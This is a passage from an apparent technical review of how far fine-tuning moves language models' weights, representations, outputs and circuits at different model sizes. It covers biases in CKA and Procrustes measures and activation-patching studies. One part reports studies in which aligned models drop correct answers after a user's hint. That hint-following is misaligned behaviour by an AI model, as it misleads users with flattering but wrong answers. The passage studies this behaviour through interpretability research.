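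Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the theory to pretrained networks and the early steps of Adam. Their result assumes that the wider a pretrained model is, the better it does on the new task before any fine-tuning, and that an infinitely wide one solves it perfectly. This is close to the reuse argument, because a model that can already nearly do the task changes little.

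One test of the idea used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. The model was fine-tuned on 14 language tasks with only 16 or 64 examples per label. The test checked whether a kernel calculation could match the result, whether the linear formula recovered at least half of the improvement, and whether the kernel stayed about the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. For sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel calculation reached 56% accuracy, against 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a news-sorting task the kernel calculation worked, but actual fine-tuning left the kernel regime, probably because it used a larger learning rate.

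Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, deliberately pushed models towards the linear regime by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Their main experiments also used RoBERTa-base, but with LoRA. On a sentiment task, a strong penalty cut the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The same model can thus learn the same task about equally well with very different amounts of weight movement. The evidence that the penalty made training more linear is weaker, because on this task the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation grew under mild penalties and shrank only under strong ones.

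Both groups ran their main language-model tests at a single model size, so we can't tell from these results whether larger models are closer to the kernel regime. The results also show that the regime depends on the prompt, the learning rate and any penalty on weight movement, all of which can differ between two models in a published comparison.

### Weight distances in released models

Altaf and Wang both measured the relative weight change between released base models and their instruct versions.

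| Family | Measured by | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Altaf | 135M: 8.1%; 360M: 7.6%; 1.7B: 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Altaf | 0.5B: 7.8%; 1.5B: 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wang | 0.5B: 4.5%; 3B: 1.1%; 7B: 1.5% |
| Qwen3 | Altaf | 0.6B: 12.7%; 8B: 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Wang | 1B: 15.6%; 3B: 11.0%; 8B: 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Wang | 2B: 4.9% |
| OLMo 2 | Altaf | 1B, supervised stage only: 9.8% |

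In every family with more than one size, the smallest model moved the most, which fits the claim that larger models change less. The worked example predicts the opposite for a shared learning rate, so something offsets the effect of width. Wang warns, however, that models of different sizes also differ in architecture and data, and that separating these effects would take controlled studies.

Other figures from Wang show how much the training recipe alone can matter when model size is fixed. The weight change fell from 61% to 4.9%, a factor of 12, between two generations of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, and from 14% to 0.6%, a factor of 23, between two versions of Mistral's 7B model. The largest difference between sizes in the table is a factor of about 6.5, and most are under 4. The models that moved further also gained more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation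 of 0.82 across eight models. Small instruct models may have moved further simply because their developers had more to teach them.

The measurements are also rough. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf's figure is nearly twice Wang's. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version with much more training on mathematics, the figures are 156% and 47%. Wang averages over all the weights in each block, including small normalization weights that Altaf leaves out, which may explain part of the gap. Wang's paper also has two sets of averages for the same models. Mistral 7B changed by 0.6% in one and 1.6% in the other, while Qwen2.5-3B changed by 1.1% and 0.7%, so which model changed more depends on the set used.

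Averages across a whole model can hide differences between its parts. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared base and instruct Llama models at 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and found that MLP weights changed substantially more than attention weights at all three sizes. But the models span more than one Llama generation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

None of the measurements above comes from an experiment that varied only model size, and published examples are hard to find. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes an equivalent experiment that varied the amount of data, training Llama-3.1-8B on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of one instruction dataset with everything else fixed. Repeating the 100% run at each size of the Qwen3 family would provide much of the missing evidence.

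Even a small change in the weights can matter a great deal. Fine-tuning moved Mistral 7B's weights by only about 1%, but when Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the instruct model with those of the base model, its score on a set of science questions fell from 59.3% to 51.7%, though its MMLU score stayed about the same. The direction of the change also matters. When Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B that was the same size as the fine-tuning update, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to about 4%, whereas the fine-tuning update produced an instruct model that scored 64.5%.

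### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Another way to measure change is to count the weights that moved at all. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15% unchanged.

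They also noticed that larger models in a family tended to have more unchanged weights. In the Tulu 3 models, the share was 81.4% at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion. But they compared released checkpoints and noted that the exact training settings were not always available, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Their explanation is that a model needs little change to learn from text it could easily have written itself. Supervised training on a 7B model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

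Much of the effect comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which has eight significant bits, so a change to a weight w disappears if it is smaller than about |w|/256. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, typical of reinforcement learning, and at that rate rounding erased a typical step for any weight larger than about 0.0008. Nearly all the weights received a gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The small changes still build up in the high-precision copy that the trainer keeps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in the high-precision copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only 0.54% of the weights were unchanged after an update.

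Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also criticized Mukherjee and colleagues for counting two weights as equal if they differed by less than a fixed 0.00001, because the gaps between bfloat16 values are wider for larger weights. With a corrected measure, they found that 36 to 92% of weights stayed unchanged after reinforcement learning. The share did not rise steadily with model size. In released Qwen3 models it was about 79% at 4 billion parameters, 80% at 8 billion, 68% at 14 billion and 92% at 30 billion, though these models were trained differently.

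Miahi and Belilovsky come closest to a controlled size comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning settings, and about 99% of the weights were unchanged per step at every size. This would be expected if the learning rate and number format largely determine the share of weights that change. The results don't suggest that larger models change a smaller share.

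Which weights change is more interesting than how many. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60%, compared with 37 to 47% for random sets of the same size. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the weights that had changed in an earlier run matched or beat full training on their tests. Both results suggest that the pretrained model influences which weights change, as mechanism reuse would predict. But neither experiment varied the size of the model, so they don't show whether this influence grows with scale.

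## Measuring how far representations and outputs move

Distances between weights don't show how fine-tuning changes a model's response to an input. Measuring that requires running the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts and comparing their activations or output probabilities. The most popular measure of similarity between activations reads too high when there are few test texts, and the error grows with the model's width. This can make large models look as if they changed less when they didn't. With a corrected version of the measure, the change in activations between base models and their released instruct versions doesn't consistently shrink as the models get larger.

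### Three measures and what they ignore

The first two measures start from the same data. The tester picks n probe inputs, runs each one through the base model and records the activation vector at one layer, usually averaged over the tokens. These vectors form a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is the model's width. The fine-tuned model gives a second matrix, Y, of the same shape. The tester then centers both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.

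**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA) measures whether the two models arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. More intuitively, CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables, K and L, which contain the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs in the base model and the fine-tuned model, respectively. A value of 1 means that the arrangement of the inputs has not changed, so 1 − CKA measures drift.

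**Procrustes distance** scales X and Y so that each has a norm of 1, then rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible:

Δ = min ‖X − YR‖, over all rotations and reflections R

It is 0 when the two sets of activations match up to a rotation, and it can't exceed √2, or about 1.41.

Neither measure registers a rotation, a uniform rescaling or a shift shared by all inputs, so tripling *u* in the toy review-reading head would count as no change. Ignoring rotations makes sense for separately pretrained models, because their hidden units come in an arbitrary order, but it makes less sense for a fine-tuned model, which inherits its parent's coordinates. Its later layers still read roughly the same directions, so a rotation is a real change. A tester can detect these changes by also reporting the plain distance ‖X − Y‖ / ‖X‖, with no rotation or centering.

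CKA also gives low-variance directions less weight than Procrustes distance does. In CKA, a direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much, so the few strongest directions largely determine the result. Procrustes distance reacts more readily to small changes because it gives weaker directions more weight. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, made small LoRA-style changes to language models. Among the cases where accuracy had hardly fallen, Procrustes distance signaled drift in roughly 40% and CKA in about 7%.

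The third measure is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**. Li and colleagues applied it to attention patterns, but here it compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the divergence for a whole text is the sum of these token-level divergences, averaged over texts that the first model would write. It depends only on the models' outputs, so it is zero for two models that compute the same probabilities in different ways.

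All three measures give the size of a change and leave out its direction. *What Broke & Why* compares two ways of stabilizing reinforcement learning in a model whose router sends each token to specialist sub-networks. With one fix, the representations moved outward, past where the base model had them. The other fix froze the router, and the representations contracted. Both had moved, but the first model ended up more capable. (This is a correlation from one comparison, and nobody has yet reversed the direction while holding the rest fixed.)

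### Why wide models look more similar

Two unrelated sets of random numbers should have a CKA near zero, but plain CKA can put them close to 1. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both matrices have width d, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

The table shows this floor at three widths.

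| Width | 100 probe inputs | 290 probe inputs | 10,000 probe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The cause is the diagonal of the tables K and L, which holds each input's dot product with itself. In a wide model these entries are much larger than the dot products between different inputs, whatever the inputs are, and this alone makes the two tables look alike. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer matched the images people had seen, plain CKA between the recordings and an image model barely fell. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, where adding noise to the activations or scrambling which input belonged to which row made plain CKA go up.

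This bias alone can make larger models seem to change less. If activations are random and fine-tuning replaces a fifth of their variance with fresh noise, the true drift is 0.20 at every width. With 290 probe inputs, however, plain CKA would show a drift of about 0.055 at width 768 and about 0.013 at width 4,096, so drift would seem to fall by a factor of four. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which makes the floor lower than in the table, but the error still understates drift more in wider models. Using plain CKA with few inputs is not rare. For example, *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) used it to compare pretrained and fine-tuned models on 100 sentences at width 768.

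The debiased version removes the diagonal. Set the diagonal entries of K to zero, and then adjust every other entry:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i) / (n − 2) − (sum of column j) / (n − 2) + (sum of all entries) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

Do the same for L. The debiased CKA is the cosine similarity of K̃ and L̃:

CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²)

It runs from −1 to 1 and stays near zero for unrelated data at any width, but it needs the activations of all the hidden units. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), its value can be far too low when the tester samples only some of them.

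Procrustes distance has a similar bias. In a very wide space, a few hundred random points are all about equally far apart, so a rotation can carry one set almost onto another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. The tester shuffles the rows of Y so that the inputs no longer match, recomputes the similarity, and repeats this many times. The score that only, say, 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero, and a perfect match stays at 1. When Gröger and colleagues applied this to the idea that networks' representations converge as the networks grow, most of the reported trend disappeared for measures like CKA.

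They also warn against searching all pairs of layers for the best match, because a deeper model has more pairs and so more chance matches. A base model and its fine-tuned version have corresponding layers, so the tester can choose layers in advance and compare each with the same layer in the other model, without searching.

### Where in the network the change falls

Billa's study, discussed earlier, is the largest controlled study of representation drift across model sizes. Billa did 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, ranging from just over 100 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and warns that size trends can reverse between model families. Most of the models are transformers, but one is a recurrent network and one is a state-space model, a newer alternative to the transformer. The models were fine-tuned on 475,000 Wikipedia sentences. Some runs continued pretraining on these sentences, while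 others used contrastive training, which pulls representations of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart.

Billa recorded activations on 290 probe inputs before and after each run, at seven depths from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and calculated the Procrustes distance between the two sets at each depth. The main result for each run is the slope of a line fitted to those seven distances. A slope of 0.2 means that the distance rises by about 0.2 from the input end to the output end.

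The equal-step control removes the effect of larger updates near the output. After each optimizer step, it rescales every layer's update ΔW to the same share of that layer's weights W:

new weights = old weights + 0.001 × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

The control keeps the direction of each update and fixes its relative size at 0.001 per layer per step, but it does not fix the total distance a layer moves. Over the 15,625 steps, a layer whose updates pointed in random directions would end up about 12.5% of its own norm from where it started, and one whose updates pointed in similar directions would move many times further.

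These are the slopes for continued pretraining:

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal-step control |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.179 | not run |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.197 | not run |
| Pythia 160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.150 | not run |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.147 | not run |

Under ordinary training, OPT's slope stayed between 0.179 and 0.219 over a 53-fold range of sizes, and Pythia's was about as steady. So the change was concentrated towards the output to a similar degree in small and large models. Under the control, the slope fell with size in OPT and rose in Pythia. Each of these two trends is based on two sizes and one random seed, so we can't predict from either family what would happen at 7 billion parameters.

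The slope measures how the distance changes with depth, not how much the model changed overall. Under the control, the distances in Pythia 160M were 0.37 near the input, 0.96 in the middle and 0.48 at the output, which gives a slope of zero. Its distance averaged 0.71 over the seven depths, almost four times the 0.18 average for OPT 125M, which had a slope of 0.296. Billa meant the 0.001 setting to produce about as much overall change as ordinary training, but in Pythia 160M it produced about five times as much.

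Billa published only slopes for the OPT and Pythia models above 1 billion parameters, and slopes can't show whether the larger models changed less overall. The switch to LoRA at 2.7 billion parameters also limits these results. The 290 probe inputs are few for models 4,096 units wide, and Billa did not correct the distances for this. None of the runs involved instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

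In the study, total change can be compared only for BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. Billa gives full results for both the base version, with 110 million parameters, and the large version, with 340 million. Under the same settings, the average distance for continued pretraining was 0.17 in the base model and 0.22 in the large one. Across the five training objectives, the large model changed more on three and less on two. The bias from using few probe inputs can't explain the three larger changes, because it would have made the large model look more stable.

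Where fine-tuning changes a model may also depend on whether training starts from a base model or a chat model. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, swapped small groups of layers in fine-tuned models back to their earlier versions and recorded how much the loss rose. In five chat models, the loss rose most for layers whose representations had differed most from those of neighboring layers before fine-tuning, so these layers could be predicted in advance. The rank correlations between similarity to neighbors and rise in loss ran from −0.51 to −0.97. In the Llama-2-7B base model, they ran from −0.31 to 0.15, too weak to be much use for prediction. Results from fine-tuning chat models may therefore not carry over to base models, even of the same size.

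### Instruction tuning across sizes

Unlike Billa's study, Raju's compares base and instruct versions at several sizes within a family. It covers 23 pairs of released models from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and six families have more than one size. For each pair, Raju took the final-layer activations on four sets of 50 prompts (factual statements, descriptions, instructions and casual conversation) and calculated the drift in several ways. One measure is 1 minus debiased CKA. Another uses the cosine distances between all 1,225 pairs of prompts in a set, calculated separately for each model, and is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two models' distances.

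| Family | Drift by debiased CKA | Drift by rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135M: 18.3%; 360M: 24.5%; 1.7B: 19.6% | 135M: 28.3%; 360M: 41.6%; 1.7B: 30.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 135M: 12.8%; 360M: 19.1%; 1.7B: 19.6% | 135M: 29.6%; 360M: 30.5%; 1.7B: 35.2% |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B: 6.0%; 1.8B: 7.2%; 4B: 6.4% | 0.5B: 14.2%; 1.8B: 21.1%; 4B: 15.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B: 4.9%; 1.5B: 5.0%; 7B: 8.6% | 0.5B: 10.9%; 1.5B: 13.0%; 7B: 15.6% |
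| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 6.7%; 3B: 6.3% | 1B: 34.9%; 3B: 33.1% |
| BLOOM | 560M: 31.6%; 1.1B: 8.6% | 560M: 35.5%; 1.1B: 10.3% |

In four of the six families, the largest model drifted more than the smallest on both measures, though the difference was slight in Qwen1.5 and SmolLM. Drift barely changed with size in Llama 3.2. BLOOM was the only family in which drift fell substantially with size, as is commonly expected.

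SmolLM2 is the most useful row because Altaf measured weight drift in the same models. From the smallest model to the largest, relative weight change fell from 8.1% to 6.2%, while representation drift rose from 12.8% to 19.6%. Whether the larger SmolLM2 models changed less therefore depends on whether we measure weights or activations.

I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure in the table, though. The measurements cover only the final layer, and 50 prompts give a noisy estimate. Raju also wrapped the prompts in a chat template wherever the model's tokenizer had one. If the instruct model has a template and the base model doesn't, the two receive different text, and some of the measured drift comes from the template. As with the weight distances, the developers' training recipes may have differed between sizes.

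Raju also reports Procrustes distances, but they are unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. The Procrustes figure is lower than the CKA figure in all 11 pairs up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 pairs from 1.5 billion up. In Qwen2, for instance, the Procrustes figure jumps from 2.9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% at 1.5 billion, while the CKA figure hardly changes. A switch this clean across nearly a dozen families looks more like a difference in how the larger models were processed than an effect of size.

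One pair in the set is a helpful reference point because it involves no fine-tuning. It compares two Pythia models that EleutherAI pretrained separately, one of them on text with duplicates removed. Their CKA-based difference was 3.5%, lower than for any instruct model and its parent. A small difference on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model still works like its parent.

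On average, the rank-based drift was about twice the CKA drift, 25.1% against 12.9%. The gap more likely comes from the heavy weight CKA gives to the strongest directions than from CKA ignoring rotations, which is Raju's explanation. The rank-based measure ignores rotations too, because rotating the activations doesn't change the cosine distance between two prompts. When Raju added increasing noise to 15 language models, all the measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, so the choice of measure matters more for the reported amount of drift than for comparing how far one model has drifted at different times.

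The measured change also depends on the probe inputs. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar at every depth on ordinary web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. Probing only with web text could miss most of the effect of instruction tuning, so a fair test needs both kinds of input, formatted the same way for both models.

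The training method can affect similarity to the base model as much as the choice of inputs does. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared several descendants of one 64-layer base model. The instruct version had an average similarity to the base of 0.97 on questions and 0.98 on answers. A distilled version, trained to imitate another model's output, had 0.81 on questions and 0.89 on answers. Size can't explain this gap because both versions come from the same base model.

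### How far outputs move

Reference values help in judging whether a change in outputs is large. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence for many kinds of model pairs, using the same 10,000 texts throughout. The estimate is half the variance, across texts, of the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give each text, and is reported in bits per byte of text.

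| Comparison | Divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

All but the first figure are medians. Fine-tuning moved the outputs less than half as far as the typical distance between two models of the same type, but about four times as far as a new random seed moved them in the Pythia model. For comparison, the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

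Quantization stores weights at lower precision, and at 8 bits it usually does little harm. Raju found that it moved representations by only 1.4% on debiased CKA and barely affected accuracy. Oddly, on this scale it changed outputs as much as fine-tuning did. The two figures come from different sets of models, and the variance formula is an approximation that works best when the models are close, so I would use the scale for rough comparisons. For a single pair of models, it is safer to calculate the divergence token by token from the full probabilities, which takes little compute. The texts also came from a general pretraining collection, so the 0.40 may understate how much instruction tuning changes answers to instructions.

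The 66 pairs are not sorted by size, so they cannot show whether larger models' outputs move less. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) compared nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters by tracking how spread out the next-token probabilities stayed during long generations. In base models, the spread declined gradually with size. In instruct models, it collapsed early below 3 billion parameters, recovered near 7 billion and collapsed sharply at 13 billion. The models come from different families, which may explain the uneven pattern, but the results do not fit an effect that fades with scale.

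Kishino and colleagues also followed Pythia models late in pretraining, from step 120,000 to step 130,000, and found that the weights kept changing while the outputs barely did. In power-law fits, the squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, with an exponent between 0.83 and 1.1. The divergence between outputs grew far more slowly, with an exponent of 0.15 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.33 in the 6.9-billion one. In the larger model, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared weight distance by about 8 and the output divergence by about 2. This is probably because many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same outputs, so training can keep changing the weights with little effect on the outputs.

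The output exponent rose with each increase in model size, from 0.15 to 0.20, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.33. The outputs of larger models were therefore somewhat less insulated from the continuing weight drift, the opposite of what the common belief would suggest. These exponents describe how fast the change grows, not how large it is, and they come from one model family in the last stretch of pretraining. The model sees the same kind of text throughout that stretch, whereas fine-tuning switches to new data, and the outputs may respond quite differently. A fair comparison already requires saving checkpoints during fine-tuning, so a tester could fit the same two exponents at each size with little extra computing.

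## Checking whether the same mechanisms still do the work

Testing whether fine-tuning reuses a mechanism requires locating it in the base model, looking for it in the fine-tuned model, and swapping parts between the two. Measuring drift isn't enough, because the layers that change most are often not the ones a task depends on. Studies that compared circuits directly mostly found that fine-tuning keeps the old parts and strengthens, extends or rewires them. But few compared model sizes, and the usual overlap score is biased against larger models.

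### Finding the circuit in the base model

The tester first needs a task and two versions of each prompt. The clean version contains what the model needs to answer, and the corrupted version removes or changes it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that list the object in each of seven boxes and then ask what one box contains. Its corrupted prompts had different objects, box labels and questions.

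**Activation patching** runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the relative change is (0.2 − 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.75, so the component matters a lot. The same test works on a single edge, the connection that carries one component's output to another.

Testing edges one at a time is slow. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), each edge takes two forward passes. Pythia 1.4B has 80,581 edges, so one sweep would take about 161,000 passes. **Attribution patching** estimates the effect of every edge at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

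score ≈ |(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the task measure|

This assumes that the effect is linear, which fails when a component acts like a switch. In the toy review-reading head, the star rating's attention score leads by four points, so the rating gets 98% of the attention. If a patch turns that lead into a four-point deficit, attention to the rating falls by 0.96, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.14. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. With five points, it also predicts a fall of about 0.96.

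The tester then keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and measures its faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains when corrupted or average activations replace those outside the circuit. Removing the circuit should destroy the performance, and random circuits of the same size should perform much worse than the selected one.

These checks can be too lenient. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, as some evaluations do, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. In their models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits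 of the same size from a slower method, which removes connections one by one, recovered 79–99%.

The choice of corrupted prompts also affects the result. When Li and colleagues replaced the token they used to hide information, the new edge rankings correlated at only 0.71–0.72 with the old ones. The base and fine-tuned models should therefore get identical prompts, in a format both can read.

### Running the old circuit in the fine-tuned model

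The next step is to run the base model's circuit, unchanged, inside the fine-tuned model. Prakash and colleagues did this with Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Their circuit had 72 attention heads, and they left all the MLPs switched on.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
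| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, in full | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so the old circuit clearly still works after fine-tuning. But faithfulness makes the reuse look more complete than it is, because it gives credit for what the base model could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit shows only 6 or 7 of them, or about 40% of the gain. A better score is

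share of gain = (circuit in fine-tuned model − full base model) / (full fine-tuned model − full base model)

Vicuna's near-perfect 0.97 says little about how a model learns, since its accuracy barely changed.

Prakash and colleagues also searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models. They found 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. A random set of 175 of the model's 1,024 heads would include only about 12 of them. As before, the heads located the position of the right object, passed that position along and fetched the object. The added heads took on the same roles. The models therefore reused the mechanism, although it more than doubled in size.

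A comparison like this only works if the base model can do the task in the test format. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how a hint such as "I think the answer is B" leads models to abandon correct answers. When they tested base and aligned models in chat format, alignment seemed to increase this effect in four model families. But most base models could barely answer in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four families.

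### Exchanging parts between the two models

After fine-tuning, a circuit can keep the same components while the new skill comes from somewhere else. Swapping parts between the original and fine-tuned models tests this more directly, and the result depends on which parts you swap.

**Activations.** Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and its arithmetic-tuned versions on the same prompts and pasted the outputs of selected heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B. Pasting the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. But those heads write the answer, so their output gives the base model a nearly finished result. They also came from the enlarged circuit, which includes the added heads. Pasting the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position was a more telling test, because Llama-7B's own later heads had to use the signal. This also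 improved accuracy substantially.

Gupta and colleagues first found the heads that make models follow hints. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads undid 69–92% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads undid at most 8%. The researchers then replaced these heads' query and output weights in the aligned models with the base models' weights, and the aligned models followed hints about as often as before. So alignment did not build the behavior into those weights. The heads still received inputs from layers that alignment had changed, so the result doesn't rule out changes elsewhere. As a control, they copied the early layers of a supervised fine-tuned model into its base model. The base model then followed hints more often, which shows that copying weights can change behavior in this setup.

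**Attention patterns.** The same researchers studied two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that followed hints more strongly after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In six middle layers, they swapped the attention patterns of the checkpoints from before and after that stage, without changing the weights. This moved each checkpoint's response to hints 61–73% of the way to the other's level. In a first round of tests with random layers, one set in one model had about as much effect because it happened to include a layer with an important attention head. In a second round that avoided the important layers, none of the 20 random sets per model moved the response more than 30% of the way.

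These results suggest that later training mostly changed when and how strongly the models used heads that had already formed during pretraining. The experiments mainly cover multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained to trust evidence in the prompt. After supervised or preference training, the models largely used the same attention heads as the starting model. But strengthening a direction in the starting model's activations, without any training, recovered only 35% of the gain from preference training. Reusing the same heads therefore doesn't mean that a simple adjustment could have replaced the training.

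### When the base model starts out bad at the task

Most of these studies chose behaviors that the base model already had, which makes reuse likely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose tasks that the base model did badly. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of mathematics problem. Accuracy on number sequences, for example, rose from 16% to 93%. They extracted a circuit with 5% of the model's edges at the start and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Most of the circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's performance, even before fine-tuning.

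The circuit's components (nodes) changed little, while the connections between them (edges) changed two to three times as much. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by rewiring old components, and that earlier studies had found circuits mostly preserved because their models already performed well.

Part of the contrast between nodes and edges is arithmetic. By the count above, 5% of the edges in Pythia 1.4B is about 4,000 edges, and the model has only about 400 heads and MLPs. Each head or MLP has 393 connections, so even a random 5% of the edges would touch practically all of them, leaving the nodes little room to change. Some of the edge change may also be noise from the extraction. Wang and colleagues extracted circuits again after altering 10–90% of the prompts, and the edges stayed much more stable in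 the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialized one. But the rates of change they report during training don't subtract the variation that remained.

The edge changes do contain useful information, though. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%. It was 77.5% when they chose five random layers instead, and 78.4% with ordinary LoRA, which had slightly more parameters.

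Jain and colleagues, whose "wrapper" finding appears earlier, built their own models so that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. In the main experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often certain letters appear in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, the string always had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

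They tested whether the old ability survived in three ways:

- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data with the shortcut, removing just 5–15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. These neurons were the wrapper.
- **Probing.** A simple linear readout of the model's activations could still recover the count of *a*, although the model no longer gave it as its answer.
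- **Reverse fine-tuning.** Retraining the model to count *a* took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of *b*, and about 3,000 if it had not. A comparison model that had never specialized in *a* took 4,500.

Models that write children's stories showed a similar pattern when they were trained to avoid plot twists and then retrained to write them. After 30 steps of retraining, 44–88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining.

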